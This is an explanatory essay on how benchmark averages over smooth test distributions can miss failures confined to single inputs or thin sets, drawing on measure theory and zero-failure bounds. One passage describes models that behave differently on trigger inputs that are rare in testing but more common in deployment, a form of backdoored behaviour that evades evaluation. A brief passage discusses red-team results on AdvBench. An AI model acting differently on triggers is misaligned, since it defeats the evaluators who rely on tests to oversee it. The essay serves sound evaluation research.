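# Point-mass failures and averaged evaluation: what a benchmark score over a smooth test distribution can miss

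## Averages, smooth distributions and point masses

A benchmark is a set of test inputs with a rule for marking a model's answers, and a benchmark score is the average of the marks. An average can hide a rare failure, and the usual remedy is a larger sample. But a larger sample doesn't help if the model fails only on one exact input, or on a set of inputs so thin that it has no volume, and the tester draws inputs from a distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the whole space. The chance of drawing a bad input is then exactly zero, so the average is the same whether or not the model fails there. The failure can affect the average only if the distribution puts positive probability on the bad input itself (a "point mass") or on the thin set. Stating this precisely requires some measure theory, the branch of mathematics that assigns sizes to sets.

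### The score as an integral

Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the input space, which contains everything a tester could feed to the model: all images of a certain size, say, or all prompts. An input distribution, or probability measure, is a rule $P$ that gives each set of inputs a probability, with total one. A loss function $\ell(x)$ records how badly the model does on input $x$. The score is the average loss, weighted by $P$:

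$$R(P) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \ell(x)\, dP(x).$$

Most benchmarks use the simplest loss, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The failure set $F$ then contains the inputs with loss 1, and the integral reduces to $P(F)$, the failure rate. An accuracy of 97% means $P(F) = 0.03$.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) set up testing in much this way in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, with an input space, a fixed distribution over it, and a function that returns 1 for failure and 0 for success. Their function scores the system's output, because the same input may produce different outputs on different runs. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, scoring outputs is equivalent to scoring inputs.

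The test distribution is the source of the evaluation inputs, and the deployment distribution describes the inputs a model receives in real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses separate notation for the two and notes that a test can miss a failure either because the distributions differ or because deployment involves far more inputs than the test. The paper then assumes the distributions are equal to study the effect of scale. Point-mass failures arise mostly because the distributions differ, so this assumption needs the most scrutiny.

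For example, a model might take a number between 0 and 1 and handle every number correctly except $x = 0.5$, so its set of failures is $F = \{0.5\}$. Let the test distribution be the uniform distribution $U$, under which the probability of an interval is its length. The point 0.5 lies inside an interval of length 0.01, so its probability is at most 0.01. The same argument works for intervals of any smaller length, so its probability must be zero. The model therefore has a failure rate of $U(F) = 0$ and an accuracy of 100%, even though anyone can make it fail by entering 0.5.

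### Densities, point masses and null sets

A distribution has a density if there is a function $f$ such that the probability of any set $A$ is the integral of $f$ over $A$. For example, the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ has the density $f(x) = 1$ on that interval and 0 elsewhere. Mathematicians call a distribution with a density absolutely continuous. Here "smooth" means the same thing, so the graph of $f$ can have jumps, as the uniform density does at 0 and 1. Because an integral over a set of zero volume is zero, a smooth distribution gives probability zero to every single point and, in the plane, to every line.

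A density's value at a point is different from the probability of that point. The uniform density on [0, 1] equals 1 at 0.5, but the probability of drawing exactly 0.5 is 0.

A point mass, also called a Dirac measure or an atom, works the other way. The distribution $\delta_{0.5}$ gives probability one to every set that contains 0.5 and zero to every set that does not. Under $\delta_{0.5}$ the example model has a failure rate of 100%. Mixtures fall in between. If 99% of inputs come from the uniform distribution and 1% are exactly 0.5, then

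$$P = 0.99\,U + 0.01\,\delta_{0.5}, \qquad P(F) = 0.99 \cdot 0 + 0.01 \cdot 1 = 0.01.$$

A null set of $P$ is a set with probability zero under $P$, and a property holds "almost everywhere" if the inputs that lack it form a null set. A null set can contain infinitely many inputs. Suppose a worse model fails on every fraction ($1/2$, $1/3$, $2/3$, $1/4$ and so on), so that every interval, however short, contains failures. All the fractions can be put in a list, so the probability of a failure is the sum of the probabilities of the items on it. Each item has probability zero under $U$, so the sum is zero. This model is therefore also correct almost everywhere with respect to $U$ and scores 100%.

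The support of a distribution is the set of points around which every neighbourhood has positive probability. When the distribution is smooth, a point in the support still has probability zero of appearing in the sample. The point 0.5 lies in the middle of the support of $U$. Of 10,000 uniform draws, about 20 will land within 0.001 of it, and the example model will pass on all 20. A failure at $x = 3$ would differ because 3 lies outside the support and no test input comes near it. A tester who looked at the range of the test data might reasonably worry about the region around 3, but would see no reason there to worry about 0.5.

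### Lebesgue's decomposition

Smooth distributions and point masses do not exhaust the possibilities. Lebesgue's decomposition theorem, in its refined form, splits any distribution on ordinary space into three parts, and it does so in exactly one way:

$$P = P_{\text{smooth}} + P_{\text{points}} + P_{\text{sc}}.$$

The uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ is purely smooth. The roll of a die consists purely of point masses, six of them with weight $1/6$ each. The last part, called singular-continuous, gives zero weight to each single point but puts all its weight on a set of zero volume. The standard example on the line is the Cantor distribution. To construct it, we remove the middle third of $[0,1]$, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. At each stage, a fair coin flip decides whether the random number falls in the left or the right piece. After $k$ stages, each remaining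 piece has probability $2^{-k}$, which tends to zero, so the distribution has no point masses. The total length of the pieces is $(2/3)^k$, which also tends to zero, so the distribution has no density.

Singular-continuous distributions are common in more than one dimension. For example, suppose $t$ is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ and the output is the point $(t,t)$ in the unit square. No single point has positive probability, but every output lies on the diagonal, which has no area. The uniform distribution on the surface of a ball is also singular-continuous, since the surface has no volume.

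*GRAIN* (2026) gives a short proof that any differentiable surface of dimension $k$ has zero volume inside a space of larger dimension $m$. If we cut the surface's $k$-dimensional coordinate patch into $N^k$ small cubes, each cube maps into an $m$-dimensional box with sides proportional to $1/N$ and volume proportional to $N^{-m}$. The total volume of the boxes is proportional to $N^{k-m}$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows because $k$ is smaller than $m$. For example, the diagonal of the square can be covered with $N$ squares of side $1/N$, which have a total area of $1/N$.

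*Learning Mixtures of Nonparametric and Convolutional Measures on Effectively Low-dimensional Affine Spaces* (2026) considers data that come with probability $p$ from a distribution on flat lower-dimensional pieces and otherwise from a smooth one. If two such mixtures produce the same overall distribution, the theorem's uniqueness means they have the same $p$ and the same two components. In the running example, the 1% atom at 0.5 is therefore not equivalent to a tall spike in the density. Even a spike one millionth wide gives the exact point 0.5 probability zero, so a model that fails only there still gets full marks under that density.

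### Distributions that share no ground

Two distributions are mutually singular if some set has probability one under the first and zero under the second. The uniform distribution $U$ and $\delta_{0.5}$ are mutually singular, with $\{0.5\}$ as the separating set. So are the uniform distribution on the square and the uniform distribution on its diagonal. The mixture $0.99\,U + 0.01\,\delta_{0.5}$ is a milder case because it overlaps heavily with $U$. Its singular part has weight 0.01 and accounts for all of the failure.

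Two distributions can be mutually singular and still look alike. In *Probability flow ODEs in score-based and reflected diffusion models*, Cont (2026) studies how a diffusion model (a generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise) adds random noise to data lying exactly on a sphere inside a larger space. The simplest version is a circle lying flat in three-dimensional space. Noise of any positive variance $t$ gives the points a smooth density that is positive everywhere, but without noise they have no density. At height zero, where the circle lies, the density of the vertical coordinate is $1/\sqrt{2\pi t}$. This is about 4 for $t = 0.01$ and about 40 for $t = 0.0001$, and it grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

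A model that fails on exactly that circle has a failure rate of zero at every positive noise level, even levels far too low for anyone to see, and 100% at zero noise. *SSI-DM* (2026), also on diffusion models, notes more generally that noisy samples almost surely miss the surface on which the data lie. For small noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, it estimates their distance from the surface as about $\sigma\sqrt{d-n}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the space and $n$ that of the surface. In high dimensions, then, adding a little noise to real inputs can move them a good distance. If $d-n = 10{,}000$, noise of 0.01 per coordinate puts a typical sample about 1 unit from the surface.

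### Zero according to which measure?

Whether a set has measure zero depends on the measure. Textbooks usually default to volume, but the only measure a test score uses is the test distribution $P$. A failure set $F$ therefore does not affect the score when $P(F) = 0$.

The difference matters when the data lie on a set with zero volume. The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data, such as photographs, lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) states the exact form as $P(X \in M) = 1$, where $X$ is a random data point and $M$ is the surface. The survey explains that the right measure is then Hausdorff measure rather than ordinary volume. Hausdorff measure generalises length and area to a surface inside a higher-dimensional space, and the data can have a density with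 respect to it.

If the exact form holds, the set of all realistic photographs has zero volume. A model that failed on every one of them would have a failure set of zero volume but a failure rate of 100% on a test of photographs. Conversely, a model could fail on every image of random static, which takes up nearly all the volume of pixel space, without lowering its score on that test. The volume of a failure set therefore does not determine how much it lowers the score.

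Measuring failures by length instead of area still misses some of them. If the test data are spread uniformly along the diagonal of the square, a model that fails on the whole diagonal now scores zero. But a model that fails only at the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ still scores 100%, because a point has zero length as well as zero area.

Cont cautions that data clustered near a surface can still have a positive density in the full space, so conclusions about data exactly on a surface may not apply to them. Treating data as lying exactly on a surface is an idealisation, and how well it fits has to be tested for each kind of data.

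### The benchmark is a sum of point masses

So far $P$ has been the distribution that a benchmark is meant to represent. The benchmark itself is a finite list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and it corresponds to a distribution of its own, the empirical measure:

$$P_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{x_i}, \qquad \int \ell\, dP_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i).$$

The empirical distribution $P_n$ consists entirely of atoms. The published score is an average over $P_n$, but readers usually want to know the average over $P$.

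The two can disagree in either direction. A tester who writes a benchmark by hand for the example model might well choose the eleven inputs $0, 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$, which include 0.5, so the model fails one item in eleven, about 9%. A tester who draws eleven inputs at random from $U$ will record no failures. Both measurements are correct. The first overstates the failure rate under $U$, which is zero, but only the first reveals the bug.

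Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call average performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and average performance on all potential questions similar to them "generalized accuracy". According to NIST's web summary, *New Report*, the uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it has to allow for the choice of questions. When they evaluated 22 large language models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If an evaluator reports one percentage without saying which accuracy it estimates, the reader has to guess.

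When $P$ is smooth, the set $\{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$ has probability one under $P_n$ and zero under $P$, so the two distributions are mutually singular, however large $n$ is. A model that has memorised the benchmark and fails on everything else therefore has 100% accuracy on the benchmark and 0% under $P$, the largest possible gap.

This is consistent with the law of large numbers, under which $P_n(F)$ converges to $P(F)$ as the sample grows if the failure set $F$ is fixed before the draws. The memorising model's failure set depends on the draws, so the law does not guarantee convergence for it. A result by Li and colleagues has a related limit. They prove that the probability of meeting a new kind of failure falls to zero as testing continues, provided that the possible outputs form a countable set, meaning one whose members can be put in a list. Without that condition, new kinds of failure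 could keep appearing at a steady rate forever.

### No failures in $n$ draws

Suppose now that the failure set was there beforehand and has some positive probability $p = P(F)$. One random draw misses it with probability $1-p$. Independent draws multiply, so the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ draws is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To turn a clean result into a bound on $p$, ask how large $p$ could be before a clean result became surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a chance below 5%, solve $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

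$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ draws without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Draws, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | $3/n$ | Chance that a model failing on 0.1% of inputs passes every draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 90.5% |
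| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 59.4% |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% | 12.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 5.0% |

The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, trace it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and warn against reading the bound as an estimate. After 100 patients without harm, the risk could be as high as 3%, but it is probably much lower. For a single best guess, they propose $2/(5n)$, which is 0.4% here.

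*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, that clean run favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about fourteen to one, which is strong evidence. But when the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate against the lower, so even prior odds shift only to about a 44% probability of the higher rate. How informative a clean run is depends almost entirely on how rare the failure is.

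The derivation has conditions that real tests may not fully meet. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate plain descriptions into SysML v2, a modelling language for engineers, and correct the result until it passes a conformance check. All 604 test cases eventually passed, so the 95% bound on the failure rate is about 0.5%. The paper limits this bound to cases from the mixture of prompts and models that it tested, and disclaims any conclusion about arbitrary text. The same limit applies whenever the rule is used, because $p$ is a probability under the distribution that supplied the draws. The cases may also not be independent. If one prompt went to several models, those cases may tend to pass or fail together, which would make the effective $n$ smaller than 604.

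Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, use the formula to choose the size of a test for software that estimates shoppers' ages. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% takes about 60, 600 or 1,500 under-age faces with no failures. They treat these sizes as rules of thumb, partly because the formula assumes the same chance of failure on every face, and a 17-year-old is harder to classify than a 12-year-old. The bound still holds for the average failure rate over that mix of ages if the trials are independent, because the probability of no failures is then at most $(1-\bar p)^n$, where $\bar p$ is the average failure probability.

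More seriously, as they acknowledge, their method sets the software's decision threshold after the test, at the level where no under-age face gets through. This guarantees a clean result, so a reliability estimate based on it may be optimistic.

The bound also holds only if the tester chose the failure set and the number of draws in advance. *CITE* (2026) studies drawing many answers from a language model and taking the most common one, which requires a ceiling on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared, valid at every point in the sampling. An answer of probability $u$ stays unseen through $t$ draws with probability $(1-u)^t$, the same formula as before, but a ceiling that covers all answers and all stopping times at once has to be higher. With 1,000 draws and a total error allowance of 5%, the ceiling in *CITE* is about 0.88%, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three. Li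 and colleagues build their own bound for the same reason, since developers look at the results as they arrive and stop when they feel reassured, which invalidates a guarantee computed for one sample size.

These refinements make no difference for the model that fails only at 0.5. Its true failure rate $p$ under $U$ is zero, so the chance of a clean result is $(1-0)^n = 1$ for every $n$, and the upper bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

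### When the same input can pass and fail

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an input may fail on one run and pass on the next. The failure set then needs a finer description. For each input $x$, let

$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{the output fails} \mid x)$$

be the failure probability of that single input. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability and find that many queries have values that are small but not zero, including attempts at misuse that the model refuses on most runs. For a deterministic model, $p(x)$ is 1 on the failure set and 0 elsewhere. In general the failure rate is the average $\int p(x)\, dP(x)$, and anyone who still wants a failure set has to pick a threshold $\tau$ and collect the inputs with $p(x) > \tau$. A threshold of zero is rarely useful, since a model that samples its words gives almost any output some minute probability.

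An average over inputs mixes two kinds of unreliability. A model that always fails on 17% of questions and a model that fails 17% of the time on every question both score 83%. NIST found a less extreme contrast between two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. Results on the task about reading small tables were more consistent across runs of the same question, and varied more between questions, than results on the task about logical fallacies.

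One run cannot separate the two cases, because it returns only a pass or a fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeated fixed prompts with fixed settings and found failure probabilities above zero in every configuration it sampled. The zero-event bound also applies to $K$ runs of one prompt instead of $n$ different prompts. *REIN* (2026) uses it for correct answers. If 16 attempts at a question produce none, then with 90% confidence the model's chance of solving it is at most $1 - 0.1^{1/16}$, or 13.4%. The same calculation bounds the chance of failure when none of the runs fail.

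Testers sometimes speak of "more samples" without saying whether they mean more inputs or more runs of each input. Suppose the example model fails at 0.5 only one time in five, so that $p(0.5) = 0.2$ and $p(x) = 0$ everywhere else. A tester who suspects 0.5 and runs it 16 times will miss the failure with probability $0.8^{16}$, under 3%. A tester who draws inputs from $U$ will learn nothing about 0.5, even by running each input a million times. A user who types 0.5 ten times will see at least one failure with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 89%.

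## Why a smooth test distribution cannot register a measure-zero failure

The model that fails only at 0.5 is one instance of a general argument with three premises:

1. The score is the integral of the loss against a test distribution $P$.
2. $P$ is smooth, with density $f$.
3. The failure set $F$ has zero volume.

Take two models that behave identically outside $F$. On $F$ the good one is right and the bad one is wrong. Their scores differ by

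$$\int_{\mathcal{X}} (\ell_{\text{bad}} - \ell_{\text{good}})\, dP = \int_{F} \big(\ell_{\text{bad}}(x) - \ell_{\text{good}}(x)\big) f(x)\, dx = 0,$$

since the losses cancel outside $F$ and an integral over a set of zero volume is zero. The models may share plenty of ordinary failures, which lower both scores equally. Severity makes no difference either. If a wrong answer at 0.5 costs a million times as much as a wrong answer anywhere else, it adds a million times zero.

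### More draws, other densities and training

A larger test doesn't help, because each draw has probability zero of landing in $F$, and so the probability that any draw lands there is zero even in an infinite sequence. With probability one, the tester sees only inputs on which the two models behave identically. Any statistic the tester computes from these draws, whether a mean, a median or a worst result, is therefore equally uninformative about $F$.

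Even if a tester suspects trouble near 0.5 and draws from a narrow bell curve centred there, the exact input 0.5 still has probability zero, because the bell curve is also smooth. The tester has to give 0.5 positive probability to test it, and even then the final score may not show the failure. Li and colleagues let the tester draw from a distribution $Q$ other than the reference distribution $P$, as long as $P(x)/Q(x)$ stays below a known constant. Weighting each result by this ratio (importance sampling) turns draws from $Q$ into an estimate for $P$. Suppose half the draws come from the uniform distribution $U$ and half are exactly 0.5. The ratio of $U$ to this mixture is 2 at every other input and 0 at 0.5. The example model fails about half its tests, but those failures all get weight zero, so the corrected failure rate is 0%. That rate is correct for $U$, but a tester who reads only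 the corrected rate will miss a failure that is obvious in the uncorrected results.

Training has the same limitation. Most models learn by adjusting their parameters to reduce the average loss on a sample. If the sample comes from a smooth distribution, it almost surely contains no member of $F$, and the expected loss does not depend on the model's outputs on $F$. Reducing the loss therefore does not require the right answer at 0.5. The model may still be right there because of its form. If the model and the right answer are both continuous, and they agree at every other point near 0.5, they must also agree at 0.5.

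Working software contains a failure of exactly this kind. Neural networks train with the help of automatic differentiation, a procedure that computes the slope of a program's output by applying the chain rule to each step. Many networks use the function $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$, which has a corner at 0 and therefore no slope there. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two standard software libraries, use 0 by convention. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, discuss the program

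$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

which returns $x$ for every $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere. At $x = 0$ automatic differentiation adds up two conventional zeros and returns 0. At every other number it returns 1, so a test on random real numbers would give it full marks.

### A point mass on any failing input

If the failure set $F$ contains any input $x_0$, then $\delta_{x_0}(F) = 1$, where $\delta_{x_0}$ is the distribution that always draws $x_0$. A non-empty failure set of measure zero therefore gives a failure rate of 0% under every smooth distribution and 100% under some other distribution, so a score computed under a smooth distribution does not bound the failure rate under that other distribution.

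In between lie deployment distributions that put a little weight on the failing inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that behave differently on certain trigger inputs, which have probability $\varepsilon$ in evaluation and a larger probability $\delta$ in deployment. Let $\ell_1$ be the average loss on trigger inputs and $\ell_0$ the average loss on the rest. If these two averages are the same in both settings, the deployed loss exceeds the tested loss by

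$$(\delta - \varepsilon)(\ell_1 - \ell_0).$$

With a thin trigger set and a smooth test distribution, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the gap is $\delta(\ell_1 - \ell_0)$. The test data carry no information about either $\delta$ or $\ell_1$. The paper keeps all losses between 0 and 1, so a trigger probability of 1% can shift the average by at most 0.01. Without that cap, the gap can be much larger. If the wrong answer at 0.5 has a loss of one million and 1% of users enter 0.5, this input alone adds 10,000 to the average deployed loss, while the tested loss is zero.

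Picking inputs by hand amounts to placing point masses, so it can find such failures, but only if the tester picks the right inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* also allows an evaluator to choose each input based on earlier outputs. Without a hint about where the bug is, this adds little, because as long as every answer is correct, the evaluator's strategy produces the same list of inputs it would produce for a model with no bug. That list has measure zero, so it misses a bug at a uniformly random point in $[0,1]$ with probability one.

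### Where the premises can fail

Real test distributions are rarely smooth in the strict sense, because computers store only finitely many numbers and texts. A common type of random-number generator returns one of $2^{53}$ evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, so it produces exactly 0.5 about once in nine quadrillion draws. With inputs like these, the probability of drawing a single failure point is tiny but not zero, so a test can find the failure but may need an impractical number of draws.

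A guarantee that holds almost everywhere on the real numbers can also fail at every number a computer can represent. Earlier work had proved that automatic differentiation is correct almost everywhere for a large class of programs. But a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and a finite set has measure zero in the reals, so automatic differentiation could be wrong at all of them without contradicting the theorem. Lee and colleagues construct such a case by adding up one ReLU trick for each representable number. The resulting program computes $x$ plus a constant, but automatic differentiation gets its slope wrong at every input the program can receive. They also prove that this cannot happen in ordinary designs where every neuron has its own additive constant (a bias parameter). In these networks, automatic differentiation returns the true derivative wherever one exists. The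 parameter settings with no derivative make up at most a fraction $n/|\mathbb{M}|$ of all settings, where $n$ is the number of corners in the network's activation functions and $|\mathbb{M}|$ is the number of representable values. For a million ReLU neurons and 32-bit numbers, this bound is about 0.02%.

The premise about zero volume is open to a different objection. A continuous model that is clearly wrong at one input is also wrong at inputs close enough to it, provided that the right answer varies continuously, so its failure set has some volume. That volume can be tiny. Consider

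$$t(x) = \frac{\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5 + w) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5 - w)}{w}.$$

Suppose a model computes a function that is zero everywhere except between $0.5 - w$ and $0.5 + w$, where its graph is a tent of height 1. If the right output is always 0 and an error above one half counts as a failure, the failure set is an interval of length $w$. With $w$ at one millionth, a tester needs about three million uniform draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Three ReLU neurons can build this function, but that doesn't imply that training would produce it.

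### A line that no sample meets

Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and reports which is larger, but crashes when they are equal. If the test pairs are drawn uniformly from the unit square, the failures lie on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, which has zero area, so the crash has probability zero of affecting the score. This failure is more worrying than the one at 0.5 because equal numbers are common in real data such as prices and exam marks.

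A tester might try to get around this by asking how often the model fails given that the two numbers are equal. If the model crashes on every tie, the answer is "always". If it mishandles only some ties, the smooth distribution does not determine the answer, because conditional probability is normally the ratio $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$, which here would be $0/0$. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) works through the case where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Describing a tie as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ gives the density $\pi^{-1/2}e^{-x^2}$ along the diagonal, while describing it as $x_1/x_2 = 1$ gives $|x|e^{-x^2}$.

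The two descriptions approach the diagonal through different regions. Pairs whose difference is nearly 0 fill a strip of constant width, while pairs whose ratio is nearly 1 fill a wedge that widens away from the origin and so gives more weight to values far from 0. If the model fails only on ties between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, its failure rate "given a tie" is 52% using the strip and 22% using the wedge, even though the distribution and the set of ties are the same.

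Kolmogorov considered a similar example on the sphere in the 1933 book that gave probability theory its axioms. He concluded that conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero is inadmissible, as *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) recounts. Trésor and Lukashchuk are more permissive. They add to the model a notion of distance between inputs, which singles out one answer, but they acknowledge that somebody still has to choose the distance. For a tester, it's simpler to choose a distribution over ties directly, ideally one that resembles the ties users will send.

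### Failures near every input

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers) incorrectly. Like the earlier model that failed on every fraction, it gets a perfect score on draws from a smooth distribution. Yet it classifies $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.70710678\ldots$ correctly and 0.7071 incorrectly, and adding more decimals gives misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to $1/\sqrt{2}$.

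The classifier illustrates an early guess about adversarial examples, which are inputs, found by search, on which a model fails even though it handles nearby inputs correctly. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such inputs might be like the rational numbers, too improbable to appear in a test set but near every test case. Tanay and Griffin doubted this because they saw no reason why a trained network would learn such a strange rule. They proposed that the boundary between two classes can run close to the surface on which the data lie, so that a small step off the surface crosses it. Such failures may fill a large volume of the input space, and they have probability zero on the test only because the test data stay on the surface.

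Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, supply a mechanism that does lead towards the rational-number picture. They study classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, wrong labels included. If some labels are wrong, such a classifier must repeat the mistake at each mislabelled input and, in the constructions they analyse, in a small basin around it. They prove two things about classifiers of this type that also approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows:

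- The probability that a random input gets a different answer from the best possible classifier falls to zero.
- For any distance $\epsilon$, a large enough training set makes it highly likely that every input lies within $2\epsilon$ of an error.

We can prove the second claim by covering the input space with finitely many balls of radius $\epsilon$. If every region has some label noise, then with enough data each ball will contain a mislabelled training example, and the classifier is wrong at that example.

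For any finite training set these basins can have some volume, so such a classifier's errors may have a small positive probability. The basins become only in the limit what *Fit without fear* (2021) calls an everywhere dense set of measure zero. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) constructs a theoretical classifier whose errors have measure zero even with a finite training set, because it is wrong only at the mislabelled training examples. If it has 10,000 training inputs drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, with 5% of the labels wrong, it fails at about 500 points, on average 0.002 apart. It scores 100% on fresh draws, but 95% on the training inputs with corrected labels. The paper's experiments with handwritten digits show that label noise causes vulnerability, but according to the paper, real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would explain.

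### A failure set with no interval and half the probability

The rational numbers are everywhere and have no length. The opposite combination also exists. To build a "fat" Cantor set, start with $[0,1]$ and remove an open interval of length $1/4$ from the middle. From the middle of each of the two remaining pieces remove an interval of length $1/16$, from each of the next four remove $1/64$, and so on forever. The total length removed is

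$$\frac14 + \frac{2}{16} + \frac{4}{64} + \cdots = \frac14 + \frac18 + \frac1{16} + \cdots = \frac12.$$

The remaining set has length $1/2$. It contains no interval, because the pieces at stage $k$ are shorter than $2^{-k}$ and any interval would eventually be too long to fit inside one. A model that fails exactly on this set answers correctly at points arbitrarily close to each failure, and a picture of the failure set would show only scattered points. But its failure rate under $U$ is 50%, and ten random draws all miss the failure set with probability $1/1{,}024$. The middle-thirds Cantor set looks much the same but has length zero.

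Looking for whole regions of failure is therefore a poor way to judge whether random tests can find a problem. Sampling close to a known failure is more informative. By Lebesgue's density theorem, around almost every point of a set with positive length, the share of a small neighbourhood that belongs to the set approaches 100% as the neighbourhood shrinks. Nearly every draw from a small enough neighbourhood of a typical failure in the fat Cantor set will therefore fail, whereas almost surely no draw around 0.7071 in Tanay and Griffin's classifier will fail, however small the neighbourhood.

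### What counts as the right answer at one point

So far the right answer at each input has come from outside the data: the slope of $x$ is 1, and 0.7071 is positive. Often the only standard is the data themselves. People label inputs, and the right answer at $x$ is the average label $\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, where $X$ is a random input and $Y$ its label. Mathematicians define this conditional expectation through integrals. A function $\mu$ qualifies if, for every set $A$,

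$$\int_A \mu(x)\, dP(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \cdot \mathbf{1}\{X \in A\}\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when $X$ lies in $A$ and 0 otherwise. If $P$ is smooth, changing $\mu(0.5)$ changes none of these integrals, so a function with any other value at 0.5 qualifies equally well. *Pointwise defined version of conditional expectation with respect to a random variable* (2020) notes that the value on a null event is completely arbitrary. The distribution of inputs and labels therefore cannot establish whether a model's answer at 0.5 is a failure. Something else has to, such as a written specification, an assumption that the right answer varies continuously, or a point mass at 0.5. With a 1% point mass, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten labels for that exact input, and their average is a perfectly good estimate.

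Repeated inputs matter for a practical reason too. Imagine a large number $M$ of equally likely inputs and two possible worlds. In one, every label is a fresh coin flip, so $\mu(x) = 1/2$ throughout. In the other, each input received a permanent label by a single coin flip long ago, so $\mu(x)$ is always 0 or 1. If no input appears twice in the sample, the data look the same in both worlds. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, turn this kind of ambiguity into a limit on confidence intervals for $\mu(x)$ that have to be valid for every possible distribution of inputs and labels. Apart from constants, and with labels that contain some noise, the average length of such an interval is at least

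$$\min\left\{\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}},\, 1\right\}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ observations, the expression equals 0.1 for $M = 10{,}000$ inputs, about 0.3 for a million, and 1 for a hundred million ($n^2$) or more, where repeats become rare. A distribution without point masses behaves like infinite $M$, so the interval never shrinks below a fixed length, however large the sample. This is true even if the tester designed the input distribution and knows it exactly.

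The same limit applies to prediction. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that if a method guarantees, with no assumptions about the data, that its interval covers the true outcome with a stated probability at each input, then the interval has infinite expected length at almost every input that is not a point mass. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the two problems are closely related, and that both become manageable when the inputs are discrete. These results concern guarantees that hold for every distribution. A tester who assumes a known degree of smoothness in $\mu$ can use data from neighbouring inputs to get intervals that shrink, but must trust the assumption at exactly the points where no data can check it.

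### When one random test is nearly enough

Null sets can also help the tester. Suppose a program should compute a polynomial $q$ but computes a different polynomial $p$. It passes only on inputs where $p - q$ is zero, and the zeros of a non-zero polynomial form a null set. One draw from a smooth distribution therefore exposes the mistake with probability one.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma is the version for computers, which have to draw from a finite set. Let $r$ be a non-zero polynomial in $m$ variables with total degree $d$, and draw each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set $S$ of numbers. Then

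$$\Pr[\,r(x_1, \dots, x_m) = 0\,] \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

For degree 10 and a million values, a single random test misses the difference with probability at most $10/1{,}000{,}000$, or one in 100,000. Two independent tests both miss it with probability at most one in ten billion. These bounds don't depend on the number of variables. A deterministic test may need as many as $(d+1)^m$ evaluations, which is about $7 \times 10^{20}$ for degree $d = 10$ and $m = 20$ variables.

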